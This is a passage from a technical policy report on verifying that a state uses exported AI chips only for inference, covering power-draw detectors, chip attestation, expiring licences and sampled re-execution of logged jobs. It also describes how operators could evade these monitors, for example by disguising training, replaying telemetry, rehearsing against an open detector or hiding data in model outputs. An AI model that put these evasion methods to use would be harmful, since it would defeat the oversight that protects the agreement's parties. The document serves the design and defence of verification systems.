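| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms per day on 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|
| Any flagged window | 881,000 |
| At least 3 of 5 windows (2.5 minutes) | About 1,600 |
| At least 6 of 10 windows (5 minutes) | About one every two days |

But errors on the same GPU are unlikely to be independent. Windows from one run share the same model, software and pattern of use, so whatever causes one error will probably cause more. In the worst case, the detector would always mistake one kind of inference for training, and that kind would occupy 3.06 percent of the GPUs. The average error rate would be the same, but the same 306 GPUs would stay under suspicion all day, and waiting for more windows wouldn't clear any of them.

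Prefill could easily cause this problem, because it resembles training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The one that had also learned from examples of disguised training flagged every window of prefill. The other flagged only 2.4 percent of prefill but completely missed one of three hidden training runs. A service that reads long documents all day would therefore set off the stricter detector constantly. Inspectors could investigate once and then set the detector to accept that workload, but the recipient could then hide training that resembled it.

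### Measuring from outside the chip

The nine readings have the same basic weakness as the interconnect prototype's. Software under the operator's control collects them, so a recipient could replay a recording of genuine inference while training a model. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on chips that sign their telemetry in a way the operator can't fake.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. The probe belongs to the verifier and doesn't rely on data from the chip. From 930 five-second recordings, their detector separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not seen. They then tested four ways of disguising training. The detector caught at least 99 percent of three kinds that were new to it and 48 to 88 percent of the fourth. Adding a rule that looks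 for the brief dip in power when the optimizer runs raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent in the four models for which they report this figure.

Kimpson used a similar probe, but to check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. The verifier records examples of that work, and the monitor raises an alarm when the chip's current no longer resembles them. The monitor needs no examples of training, so it can notice a disguise that doesn't resemble earlier ones. It waited until three of five windows looked abnormal, and it caught all 188 scored episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden within declared inference, typically after three seconds.

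The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, a rate that would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour across 10,000 GPUs. But the chip was idle for most of that time and ran inference for less than half an hour, which is too little to establish a reliable rate.

This approach also depends heavily on good recordings. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recording, the monitor flagged all prefill, which made the mistake obvious. A recording that contains some training is more dangerous, because the monitor can miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training they knew about. They would also need recordings from several days, since a monitor based on a short recording from a single day flagged 29 percent of ordinary decode on other days.

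A verifier could instead put one meter on a whole data center. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's program searches the power readings for the regular rise and fall that training produces, and tracks this pattern as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. With 288 five-minute windows a day, that rate would mean about three false alarms a day for the entire site. But the team invented the simulated inference, and nobody has checked it against a real data center. The meter would also detect permitted fine-tuning, so a recipient with a small separate training cluster would need to put that cluster on its own meter.

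The rhythm of the chips' power draw matters more than the total energy they use. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training unavoidably uses more energy per token because it requires more computation. But the verifier doesn't know how many tokens the chips processed, and the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter might fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116 percent of what the machine could do in the same period using the declared number format. If the verifier could repeat the declared work and impose further restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9 percent.

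### Two other kinds of measurement

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that neither the host computer nor the GPU can be trusted. The verifier sends puzzles to the chip, each requiring a known amount of work, and times the answers. Some require a large parallel search, some require steps that must be done in sequence, and some use the same matrix multiplications as AI models. Another test checks whether data is in the chip's own memory. A slow answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else.

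Timing a chip's answers to puzzles could expose a recipient that falsely claimed its chips were idle. It is much less useful for telling what a busy chip is doing, since inference and training can both delay an answer. The puzzles also take up power and computing time that the recipient wanted for its users.

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used much more detailed counters from inside the chip to check which model it was running. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave identified families of inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but collecting its 24 counters made tasks take 13 to 54 times as long. A verifier could perhaps accept that for an occasional spot check, but not for continuous monitoring.

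### What the tests leave out

The pods discussed earlier have up to thousands of chips, but Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one machine. They expect large training runs to be easier to recognize because the chips communicate so much. This is plausible but untested, and the nine readings don't directly measure traffic on the fast links between GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single GPU, as did Kimpson, whose model had only 168 million parameters.

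The inference in these experiments was also simpler than in a commercial service. Rahman and Tajdari note that their tests did not cover serving many users at once, and Gargiulo and Kulp's inference runs consisted of prefill-style work with no decode. Kimpson, Baker and Graham warn that a group of servers reserved for prefill, or a large batch of questions processed overnight, could produce a regular pattern like that of training. False alarms may therefore be more common in real use than in the laboratory.

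Rahman and Tajdari sort all 867 training runs into categories, none of which is reinforcement learning. This is the most important omission for an inference-only agreement. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at tasks, called rollouts, which a detector correctly labels as inference. The weights change only after a program or another model has scored the rollouts. If a run generated rollouts for nine minutes and then updated the weights for one, only about two of the 20 windows in those ten minutes would contain training, and the rule that requires six flags out of ten would never raise an alarm. The rules that keep false alarms manageable can therefore make this kind of training harder to detect.

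### A detector that both sides can inspect

Rahman and Tajdari call their last round a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer stealing the detector from the regulator. That scenario would be normal between two states that distrust each other, because the recipient would want to examine any monitoring equipment in its data centers to make sure it didn't collect secrets or produce false accusations. The supplier would be just as unwilling to rely on a detector it couldn't inspect. Once the recipient had a copy, it could test its training program against the detector on its own machines and change the program until the detector no longer worked. The 43 to 87 percent range is therefore more relevant to an agreement between rivals than the 98.2 percent.

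Defenders of monitoring reply that a cheater would have to fool several signals at once. Rahman and Tajdari found some support for this by measuring a desktop computer's power use at the wall. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than its GPU reported. With some of the disguises, the difference rose to between 180 and 230 watts, because the main processor was working to hide what the GPU was doing. The GPU's own readings didn't show this extra activity.

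Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested an open detector more directly by assuming that the operator knew its program, settings and alarm threshold. Their best disguise hid training in 73 percent of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the monitor still caught 87 percent of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run. In small experiments, training with the disguise also took 93 percent more compute to reach the same result.

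That slowdown might deter a company that pays for its own chips, but it matters less to a state that already has a large allotment for inference. The 32,000 H100s in the earlier example would need about 11 days for the training run instead of six. Of the 200 simulated runs, 26 escaped detection for a day, and 25 of those would probably have escaped however long the verifier watched. A recipient that could rehearse might learn in advance how to make its run one of those 25, so its chance of being caught could be lower than the average detection rate.

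Adding more signals should make evasion harder, but each of these studies measured detection with one kind of signal at a time. The signals also come from the same work on the same chips, so a change to the training program could weaken several of them together. The parties won't know how much combining signals helps until an informed attacker has tried to evade a probe, a site meter and the chips' own telemetry at the same time.

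Even if both sides had copies of the detector, the verifier could still keep secret which chips it would check and when. Inspectors might investigate every strong alarm and also visit some pods at random, including ones that had never raised an alarm. A recipient that had practiced evading the detector still couldn't rehearse for a visit it didn't know was coming.

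## Can chips be made to run only approved programs?

A monitor has to work out what a chip is doing from signals such as its power draw. A supplier could avoid much of this guesswork by selling chips that load only approved programs and model weights. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from an American think tank, cites the iPhone, whose security hardware stops people from installing unauthorized applications. Data center chips can already prove which software they started with. Restricting a state to inference would require further features that exist mainly as designs.

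### How a chip proves what it has loaded

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about what it is or which software it has loaded. It depends on a pair of keys. The chip signs with a private key that should never leave it, and a verifier uses the matching public key to check the signature. The process has five steps:

1. The manufacturer burns a unique private key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
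2. When the chip starts, a check called secure boot confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. If the signature is wrong, the chip doesn't start. Rollback protection also makes it reject older firmware with known flaws.
3. The system "measures" the software it loads by calculating a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the software.
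4. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the measurement. The random number shows that the report is new.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with those of the programs it has approved.

Nvidia publishes few details of how its chips do this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs part of the process from messages intercepted between an H100 and its software. It presents evidence that a dedicated security processor on the chip produces the report, and that nothing else can read the burned-in key.

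The GPU's report covers only the GPU. The user's program starts on the server's main processor, inside an encrypted partition that the server's owner can't read. The main processor signs a separate report on the software loaded in that partition, so a verifier needs both reports.

Even with both reports, the verifier knows only which software the machine loaded, not what it did afterwards. PyTorch, a popular AI toolkit, can both train and run models, and its measurement is the same either way. To find out what such a flexible program did, the verifier would need other evidence, such as the results of repeating a sample of the work on trusted hardware. The same kind of report is much stronger evidence of what the machine did if the approved program can only run forward passes and has no flaw that lets users run their own code.

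### Building an inference-only mode

An inference-only mode would turn this evidence into a rule that the chip enforces. The verifier would review a program for serving users and sign its hash, then do the same for a model's weights. When the chip started, it would check both signatures, copy the weights into memory and block the program from rewriting that part of memory. The chip would also need a licence that expired unless the supplier renewed it.

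Locking the weights wouldn't be enough to prevent training, because the program still needs writable memory for users' conversations. A flexible program could use that memory to train an adapter without changing the locked weights. In the earlier example, the attention cache for 32 users took up 84 gigabytes. An adapter with 0.4 percent as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter model would need only about 4.5 gigabytes for its weights, gradients and optimizer state. The signed program is therefore the main protection, and the lock is a backup in case that program has a flaw.

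The signature on the weights would stop a recipient from using an approved program to run an evolutionary search, because the chip would reject the slightly changed models the search produces as unsigned.

The mode would make ordinary operation slower and less convenient. Operators often update their serving software, and each new version would need another review and signature. The verifier would also have to sign any model that the recipient legitimately fine-tuned on its small training cluster.

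Petrie and colleagues make the closest published proposal, which they call "irrevocably allowed workloads". Authorities would sign a particular task, such as running a specific model with specific safeguards, and the chip would always be able to do it. Under this plan, most chips meant for inference could run signed models without a licence, and users would apply for one only to run other programs.

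### What today's chips offer

Chipmakers developed most of this technology for confidential computing, which lets cloud customers keep their data hidden from the owner of the server they rent. Nvidia introduced it on GPUs with the H100, at first mainly for one GPU at a time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the hardware in Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also encrypts traffic between GPUs. The system releases the keys for a protected session only after the attestation checks succeed.

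Confidential computing now supports work spread across several GPUs on Nvidia's latest systems, although Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it didn't yet. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) tested Blackwell B300 machines that can form protected groups of up to eight GPUs. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs, about the size of some of the pods discussed earlier.

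The B300 tests also showed that attestation doesn't yet cover the software that manages the links between GPUs or the tables that route their traffic. Users can confirm that the GPUs are in confidential mode, but a supplier couldn't rely on attestation reports to confirm that a pod's connections were set up as agreed.

A more basic problem is that confidential computing protects the user, who is the party that might cheat in an inference-only agreement. Gu and colleagues note that people can run existing AI programs in confidential mode without changing them. This includes training programs, which the encryption would help hide from an inspector.

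A supplier could already use attestation to protect its own models. It could send the recipient encrypted weights and release the key only to machines that proved they had loaded an approved serving program. But a recipient that wanted to train a different model could load another program, which wouldn't need the key. To prevent this, the chip would have to block unapproved programs.

A chip could also use its attestation key to sign its telemetry, which would help with the monitoring described in the last section. If each signed reading included a fresh random number from the verifier, a recipient couldn't pass off an old reading as new. But a signature proves only which chip sent a reading, and the reading could still be false. The H100 already counts operations and data transfers, but Ansari considers these counters weak evidence against a determined cheater, because firmware can access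 them and Nvidia designed them for debugging. O'Gara and colleagues would therefore protect the meters as well as the key.

### Licences that run out

A licence is a signed message that allows one chip to do a set amount of work. Once the chip has done that work, it stops until it receives a new licence. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because a chip's owner could block any stop signal.

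*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that manufacturers could add to some existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence names a chip, has a serial number so that nobody can use it twice, and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. The paper's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100.

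That is longer than the national AI service in the earlier example would need for its training run. With daily licences, the recipient could finish about a sixth of the run before the supplier could refuse to renew the licence. But the chip needs secure memory to record which licences it has used, and Petrie thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would last almost two years with weekly licences but little more than three months with daily ones. The chip could instead generate a random number and wait for a licence that matched it, which would need no permanent record.

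A clock-cycle licence can't distinguish training from inference, since both use up cycles. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests renewing licences only after auditors receive evidence that the owner has followed the rules. The supplier would also want proof that the chip had used its earlier licences, so that the recipient couldn't save them up for a long training run.

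Firmware licences depend on a few security components, which an attacker could target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip instead. Each would control an essential function, such as routing data, and block it without a valid licence. A circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits on every chip without damaging the parts they control. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as plausible but says they have no working prototypes yet.

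### A second processor that enforces the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would allow more detailed rules than a licence for clock cycles. The design puts each AI chip in a sealed enclosure, with a "guarantee processor" between the chip and everything outside. This processor can inspect the data and instructions that pass through it and block work that breaks the rules. It could enforce the inference-only mode by letting through only signed programs and weights.

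The guarantee processor would also produce signed receipts showing what data the chip had processed and how. Processors on different chips could combine their receipts into a single statement, for example that none of the chips had exceeded a training limit. The supplier could then check compliance without seeing the recipient's prompts or models.

The proposals give rough estimates of how long development would take:

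| Approach | Estimated time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Licences through a firmware update | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a robust version, and deployment within a year | Relies on the chip's existing physical security |
| Licences built into hardware | 2 to 4 years | Works only on new chips |
| FlexHEG built into AI chips | 1 to 4 years to reach all leading designs, and 3.7 to 7.9 years in total to displace older chips at the frontier | Needs extensive help from chipmakers |

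The estimate for FlexHEG starts when a chipmaker begins actively working on it. A supplier could export the new chips before they replaced older ones. Petrie and Aarne also suggest adding FlexHEG to existing machines, perhaps by replacing their network cards. This would be faster, but the added hardware might be easier for an attacker to separate from the AI chip.

Chipmakers would need a reason to do this work. In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities. It did not require chipmakers to add such features, but said that chips with them could become exempt from some export controls. CNAS later recommended a similar exemption from new restrictions.

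### A state that holds the chips

Under an inference-only agreement, the recipient keeps the chips in its own buildings, perhaps for years. Nvidia's confidential computing is meant to withstand someone who controls the server, but Gu and colleagues note that it doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. CNAS warns that commercial security hardware usually isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in secure hardware, which manufacturers then had to fix.

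Breaking into one chip wouldn't necessarily give a recipient control of the rest. Each chip has its own key, so a stolen key would let the recipient forge reports for only that chip. Hiding a training run on 32,000 chips this way would require extracting 32,000 keys. A flaw in the firmware the chips share would be much more dangerous, because the same attack might work on every chip.

The protection a supplier needs also depends on whether the recipient cares about being caught. If the recipient wants to cheat secretly and keep the benefits of the deal, seals that show signs of tampering may deter it, as long as inspectors check them. If the recipient is willing to break the deal openly, seals won't stop it, so the enclosure would have to erase the chip's keys or permanently disable the chip when someone tried to open it.

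Self-disabling chips would put honest recipients at risk too. If each enclosure disabled its chip by mistake once in a hundred years on average, a country with 32,000 chips would lose about 320 a year. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts could cause trouble in large clusters, and that sealed enclosures would make failed hardware harder to repair.

### Who controls the keys and the off-switch

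Attestation also requires trusting the manufacturer, which vouches for the chips' keys and signs their firmware. Anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing keys could approve firmware that ignores the rules or secretly collects data. An American supplier might accept this risk with chips from an American company, but the recipient might not.

One remedy is to require several signatures. Petrie suggests that a licence could need approval from a fraction of the participating regulators, such as two-thirds. FlexHEG would apply a similar rule to updates, so that no single government could change what the chips allow. But shared approval doesn't reveal functions already hidden in the hardware.

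Recipients have good reason to look for such functions. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but had a backdoor for government agencies. Concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted. Most of Nvidia's confidential computing system is closed to outside inspection. The FlexHEG proposals call for an open design, which inspectors could compare with samples of the finished chips. A small, separate guarantee processor would be easier to examine than security features spread throughout a complex AI chip.

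Open designs don't address the fear of remote shutdown, because the supplier's power to withhold licences is a declared part of the system. A country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on these chips could lose both services in an unrelated dispute. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disablement is political, since many states won't accept another state having that power over them.

The parties could let any one of several governments issue licences, but then a friendly government could keep the chips running after a real violation. Requiring a majority would reduce both that risk and the risk of a single government cutting off the recipient. Longer licences would protect the recipient from sudden pressure and network failures, but they would also give it more time to train models.

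Permanently approving some programs is a better compromise. If the supplier refused to renew a licence, the recipient could no longer run new programs, but its hospitals could keep using the permanently approved models. However, the supplier couldn't withdraw one of these models if it later proved dangerous, or reliably fix a loophole in the permanent rules. It could limit this risk by permanently approving only older, well-tested models and approving newer ones temporarily.

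## Can a recipient prove afterwards what its chips did?

A supplier that can't restrict what its chips run can ask the recipient to account for their use later. The recipient would keep records of its inference jobs, and the verifier would repeat a small random sample and check that the results match. This works with ordinary chips, including ones already in use. Repeating a sample takes little compute and catches false records very reliably. Proving that the records are complete, and that no training took place alongside the recorded work, is much harder.

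### Accounting for chip time

Compute accounting means matching nearly all of a data center's chip time to known, permitted work. According to Scher and Thiergart, the operator aims to show that too little unverified chip time remains for a violation. The table applies this to the 32,000 H100s in the earlier example, which could complete the 70-billion-parameter training run in under six days.

| Chip time not accounted for | Equivalent number of chips | Time to complete the training run |
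|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,200 | 57 days |
| 5% | 1,600 | 114 days |
| 1% | 320 | 1.6 years |
| 0.1% | 32 | 16 years |

Accounting for 90 percent of the time is therefore not enough. Petrie and colleagues propose signed receipts, which a verifier could use to check whether the FLOP on all the receipts added up to the data center's total capacity.

The verifier also has to know how long the declared work should take. Suppose the recipient says a day's inference kept all 32,000 chips busy, when better software could have done it on 24,000. Every declared job would be genuine, but the other 8,000 chips could finish the training run in 23 days. A recipient might also train on the same chips that are serving users, using the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking for declared work that seems unnecessarily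 slow, or chips that draw more power than that work requires.

Measuring power is a weak check by itself. Kimpson and colleagues built a program that hid arithmetic equal to 41 percent of an A100's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run. If the verifier repeated the declared work on its own hardware and knew the chip's clock speed, the worst case would fall from the 116 percent mentioned earlier to about 34 percent. No method for establishing the clock speed is ready for use, and without it the worst case stays near 100 percent.

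Interconnect limits would help, because the recipient couldn't easily combine spare time in separate pods into one large training run. Scher and Thiergart point out that this holds no matter how inefficient the declared work is.

### Repeating a sample

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, describes a way for rival states to check each other's records. The design also appears in a working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026). In outline, it works like this:

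1. Devices called network taps copy the data entering and leaving a group of chips, including users' prompts and the model's answers.
2. The taps calculate a hash of each stretch of data, sign it and send it to the verifier. The recipient keeps the data itself, along with a log of the model and software that produced each answer.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The recipient must produce the matching data and can't substitute a cleaner version, because that would have a different hash.
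4. The recipient loads the data into an auditing facility on its own site, where machines run the model again on the recorded prompts.
5. The facility compares the new answers with the recorded ones and releases only the result, in a format both sides have agreed on.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because each provides its own small, simple computer to make the comparison and check the other side's result. These computers can pass the heavy computation to ordinary AI chips without giving them the recorded answer, so a compromised chip can't copy it.

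This re-execution would expose a recipient that answered users with a smaller model to free up chips for training. It would also expose invented answers that the declared model never produced.

### How many jobs to check

Suppose a fraction f of the recorded jobs is false. A randomly chosen job is genuine with probability 1 − f, so n random jobs are all genuine with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false job is therefore:

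1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Jobs checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

The total number of jobs barely affects how many the verifier needs to check, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. If the national AI service generates a trillion tokens a day in answers of 1,000 tokens, it handles a billion jobs a day. The verifier could check 3,000 of them, and regenerating those answers with the 70-billion-parameter model would take one H100 a little over two hours of decoding.

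The formula assumes that the recipient finalizes its records before it knows which jobs the verifier will choose. It also assumes that every false job fails the check. If only half of them fail, the verifier needs about twice as many checks.

The sampled jobs must also be independent. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) calculates that checking 3,200 answers gives a 96 percent chance of detection if one record in a thousand is false. But those answers come from 50 batches of 64, since chips process many requests together. If the recipient falsified whole batches, the verifier would have only 50 independent checks, and the chance of detection would fall to about 5 percent. Spreading the sample over 3,200 batches would solve this, though it would take more computation if the verifier had to repeat each batch in full.

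The verifier should also sample by chip time rather than by number of jobs, because a recipient could hide a lot of training behind a few records of unusually long jobs. If the records for 5 percent of chip time were false, 59 checks a day would give a 95 percent chance of detection on the first day. The training run would need 114 days at that rate.

The formula's biggest limitation is that it covers only recorded work, so sampling the records can't detect training that was never recorded.

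### Recording what enters and leaves

Network taps make it harder to leave things out of the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" for every link between a data center and the outside world, mainly to stop a recipient from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work.

The device would hash the contents of all traffic. It would also overwrite parts of each packet that could carry a secret message, such as padding. Packet timing could carry a message too, so the device would release packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the overwritten fields need random values, which the two sides would generate jointly so that neither could choose them. Passive optical splitters, which copy a light signal without processing it, would let each side see what the other's equipment sends.

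The model's answers could still carry hidden data. If the verifier accepts small differences when it repeats a job, the recipient can encode data in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this allows about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. At a trillion tokens a day, that is 12.5 gigabytes a day, enough to smuggle out the 70-billion-parameter model in 11 days. Requiring exact repetition would prevent most of this. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* applies the more general principle that the better a permitted computation predicts an output, the less hidden data that output can carry.

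Even a perfect gateway doesn't prevent training inside the data center. The recipient could keep the new model there until ready to break the deal openly. The LessWrong draft says taps could instead surround each inference pod of a few hundred chips, so that gradients passing between pods would go through the taps.

The draft also describes a way to clear out a hidden training run. The verifier fills a pod's memory with random data, then asks for random pieces of it back. If the memory is full, it has no room for another model's weights and optimizer state. This would take tens of minutes for the pod's main memory and hours for its disks, and users would lose service while it ran.

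### Can inference be repeated exactly?

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, even when the software always picks the most likely token. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order can change the total. If a computer kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 would come to 100 when added from left to right, but 101 if it added the two small numbers first. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that such differences can change which token the software picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

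Cankaya tested unmodified versions of two popular inference programs on rented Nvidia GPUs. Under the same conditions, the results usually matched to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. The only truly random results came from software for some compressed models, which added partial results in whatever order they arrived. To repeat other work exactly, a verifier needs to know:

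- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the operator split the model among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests in each batch

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one number per step. The verifier also needs the settings for any random choice of tokens.

The verifier may not need the same type of chip as the recipient. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates Nvidia GPUs' rounding on an ordinary processor. In tests on parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, it exactly matched the GPUs' results, including all 71 million numbers compared in an attention block. The program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models or other companies' chips.

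Exact repetition still depends on choosing the right software. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that four of 20 repeated GPU runs produced different tokens, even with a fixed model and input. An agreement should therefore require the recipient to use a setup that both sides have already tested.

Operators can also use software that gives the same answer whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), an early version reduced throughput by about 61.5 percent, and later work cut the loss to about 34 percent. Cankaya cites a loss of about 20 percent, along with DeepSeek's claim of minimal overhead for its V4 model. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of each batch fixed, so other users' requests can't affect an answer. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the rounding problem by using whole numbers, and its language-model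 test gave identical results on two processor families.

Making answers independent of batch size removes evidence that is useful for compute accounting. With ordinary software, rounding errors can reveal how many requests a chip processed together. This makes it harder for a recipient to claim that it served users in small, inefficient batches when it had packed them onto fewer chips. Cankaya suggests an agreement could require software that preserves this evidence. The evidence would still be incomplete, because batch size stopped affecting prefill results once prompts were longer than about 4,000 tokens.

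Training is harder to repeat exactly than inference. Software for the backward pass more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, and pooling gradients across chips can do the same. Any difference changes the weights, so it carries over into every later step. Developers can avoid this with more predictable software, which Cankaya says they already prefer for frontier training. Under an inference-only agreement, the problem would mainly affect the small cluster where the recipient is allowed to fine-tune models.

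### Mismatches, secrets and cost

A mismatch doesn't prove that the recipient cheated, because a software bug or a cosmic ray could also cause one. If one honest job in 10,000 failed, a verifier checking 3,000 jobs a day would see about two failures a week. It couldn't treat each one as a violation, and a cheater could blame a real violation on a fault. The LessWrong draft recommends measuring the usual faults before relying on the system and agreeing on how to investigate new ones. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification, then moving to more intrusive checks, temporary pauses or partial penalties. The failure rate would also help distinguish cheating from faults. If the recipient falsified one job in a thousand, the verifier would see about three more failures a day.

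Recipients will also worry about exposing trade secrets and users' conversations. Under this design, prompts and model weights stay on the recipient's site, and the verifier receives only hashes and agreed results. The hashed data would need to include a random value. Otherwise, the verifier could guess a short prompt and check whether its hash matched.

Keeping the records creates a privacy problem even if the verifier never sees them. Cankaya and colleagues note that services often send each token separately, with about 200 bytes of packaging. At that rate, the national service would produce about 200 terabytes of records a day. They consider the storage affordable, but a health ministry might worry more that thieves could steal its doctors' prompts, or that privacy rules require it to delete them. The parties could agree to keep records for a shorter time, but the verifier would then lose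 the chance to re-examine old records with better software, which the LessWrong draft counts as an advantage of the design.

The draft's target is a cost below 10 percent of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent. Re-execution would use little of that budget. For 3,200 answers a day from a model with 100 billion active parameters, Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do the basic arithmetic, though imitating a GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as many. Building and guarding the taps and the auditing facility would probably cost much more than re-execution.

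A zero-knowledge proof would let the recipient prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, so the parties wouldn't need an auditing facility. Such proofs are still slow for large models. *Seal, Then Sample* reports that running and proving a single inference job with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took almost 14 hours, even though the proof covered only five of the calculation's 163 sections. Checking the proof took 46 seconds.

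### Chips outside the records

None of this reveals chips that the recipient never declared, and the LessWrong draft excludes them from its scope. The supplier in an inference-only agreement knows how many chips it delivered and can check that they are still in place, but it may not know about chips the recipient made itself or bought elsewhere.

A recipient could train a model on undeclared chips, or use them to answer users' prompts while the shared chips trained one. It might choose the second if its undeclared chips were good at inference but poor at training. It would then have to get the answers into the monitored data center, perhaps disguised as prompts, and Cankaya and colleagues' gateway doesn't limit hidden messages in incoming data. Exact re-execution would make this harder, because a different type of chip usually rounds differently, so its answers wouldn't match the re-executed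 ones.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that known clusters did nothing else, and that no large clusters remain hidden. They propose six "layers", each of which could cover all four tasks if fully developed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their work | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and some flaws can't be fixed after manufacture |
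| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Sensors measure signals such as power, and trusted chips repeat declared work | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Everyone who knows may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie successfully |
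| National intelligence | Agencies collect their own evidence | Other countries may be unable to check it |

The verifier could look for hidden clusters by tracking a random sample of chips from the factory until their destruction, and by using whistleblowers and intelligence. Baker and colleagues focus on violations that use thousands of chips for several months. A hidden cluster of 1,600 H100s, which would take 114 days to complete the example training run, is near the bottom of that range.

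They describe the six layers as largely independent, but taps and sensors may both need a trusted cluster to analyze what they record, so a flaw in that cluster would weaken both. They also expect that states could get around all the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, while the layers that depend on people could begin sooner.

### What exists so far

| Part of the system | What researchers have tested | What is still missing |
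|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition of inference | Many models on rented GPUs, including some split across several chips | A test on a commercial service whose operator tries to cheat |
| Secure gateway | Similar devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits per second, and a simulation of the new design at 39 megabits per second | A working device |
| Compute accounting from power | Individual A100s | A method for a whole data center |
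| Zero-knowledge proofs | A single job on a 70-billion-parameter model | Enough speed for routine checks |
| Auditing facility that both sides trust | Written designs | A facility that experts have built and tried to attack |

According to the LessWrong draft, Amodo, which built the traffic-limiting prototype mentioned earlier, is working on some of the missing parts. Amodo also hosted the GPU that Kimpson used to test whether a chip's electrical current matched its declared work. But none of these projects has tested the whole process, from recording the traffic to repeating a randomly chosen job, on a working cluster.

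Harack and colleagues think states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes would need special monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides had verified. Cankaya and colleagues say a much smaller first demonstration could consist of one inference server, one gateway and one verification server. They estimate that developing the gateway would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

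## Can inference on shared chips help train a model elsewhere?

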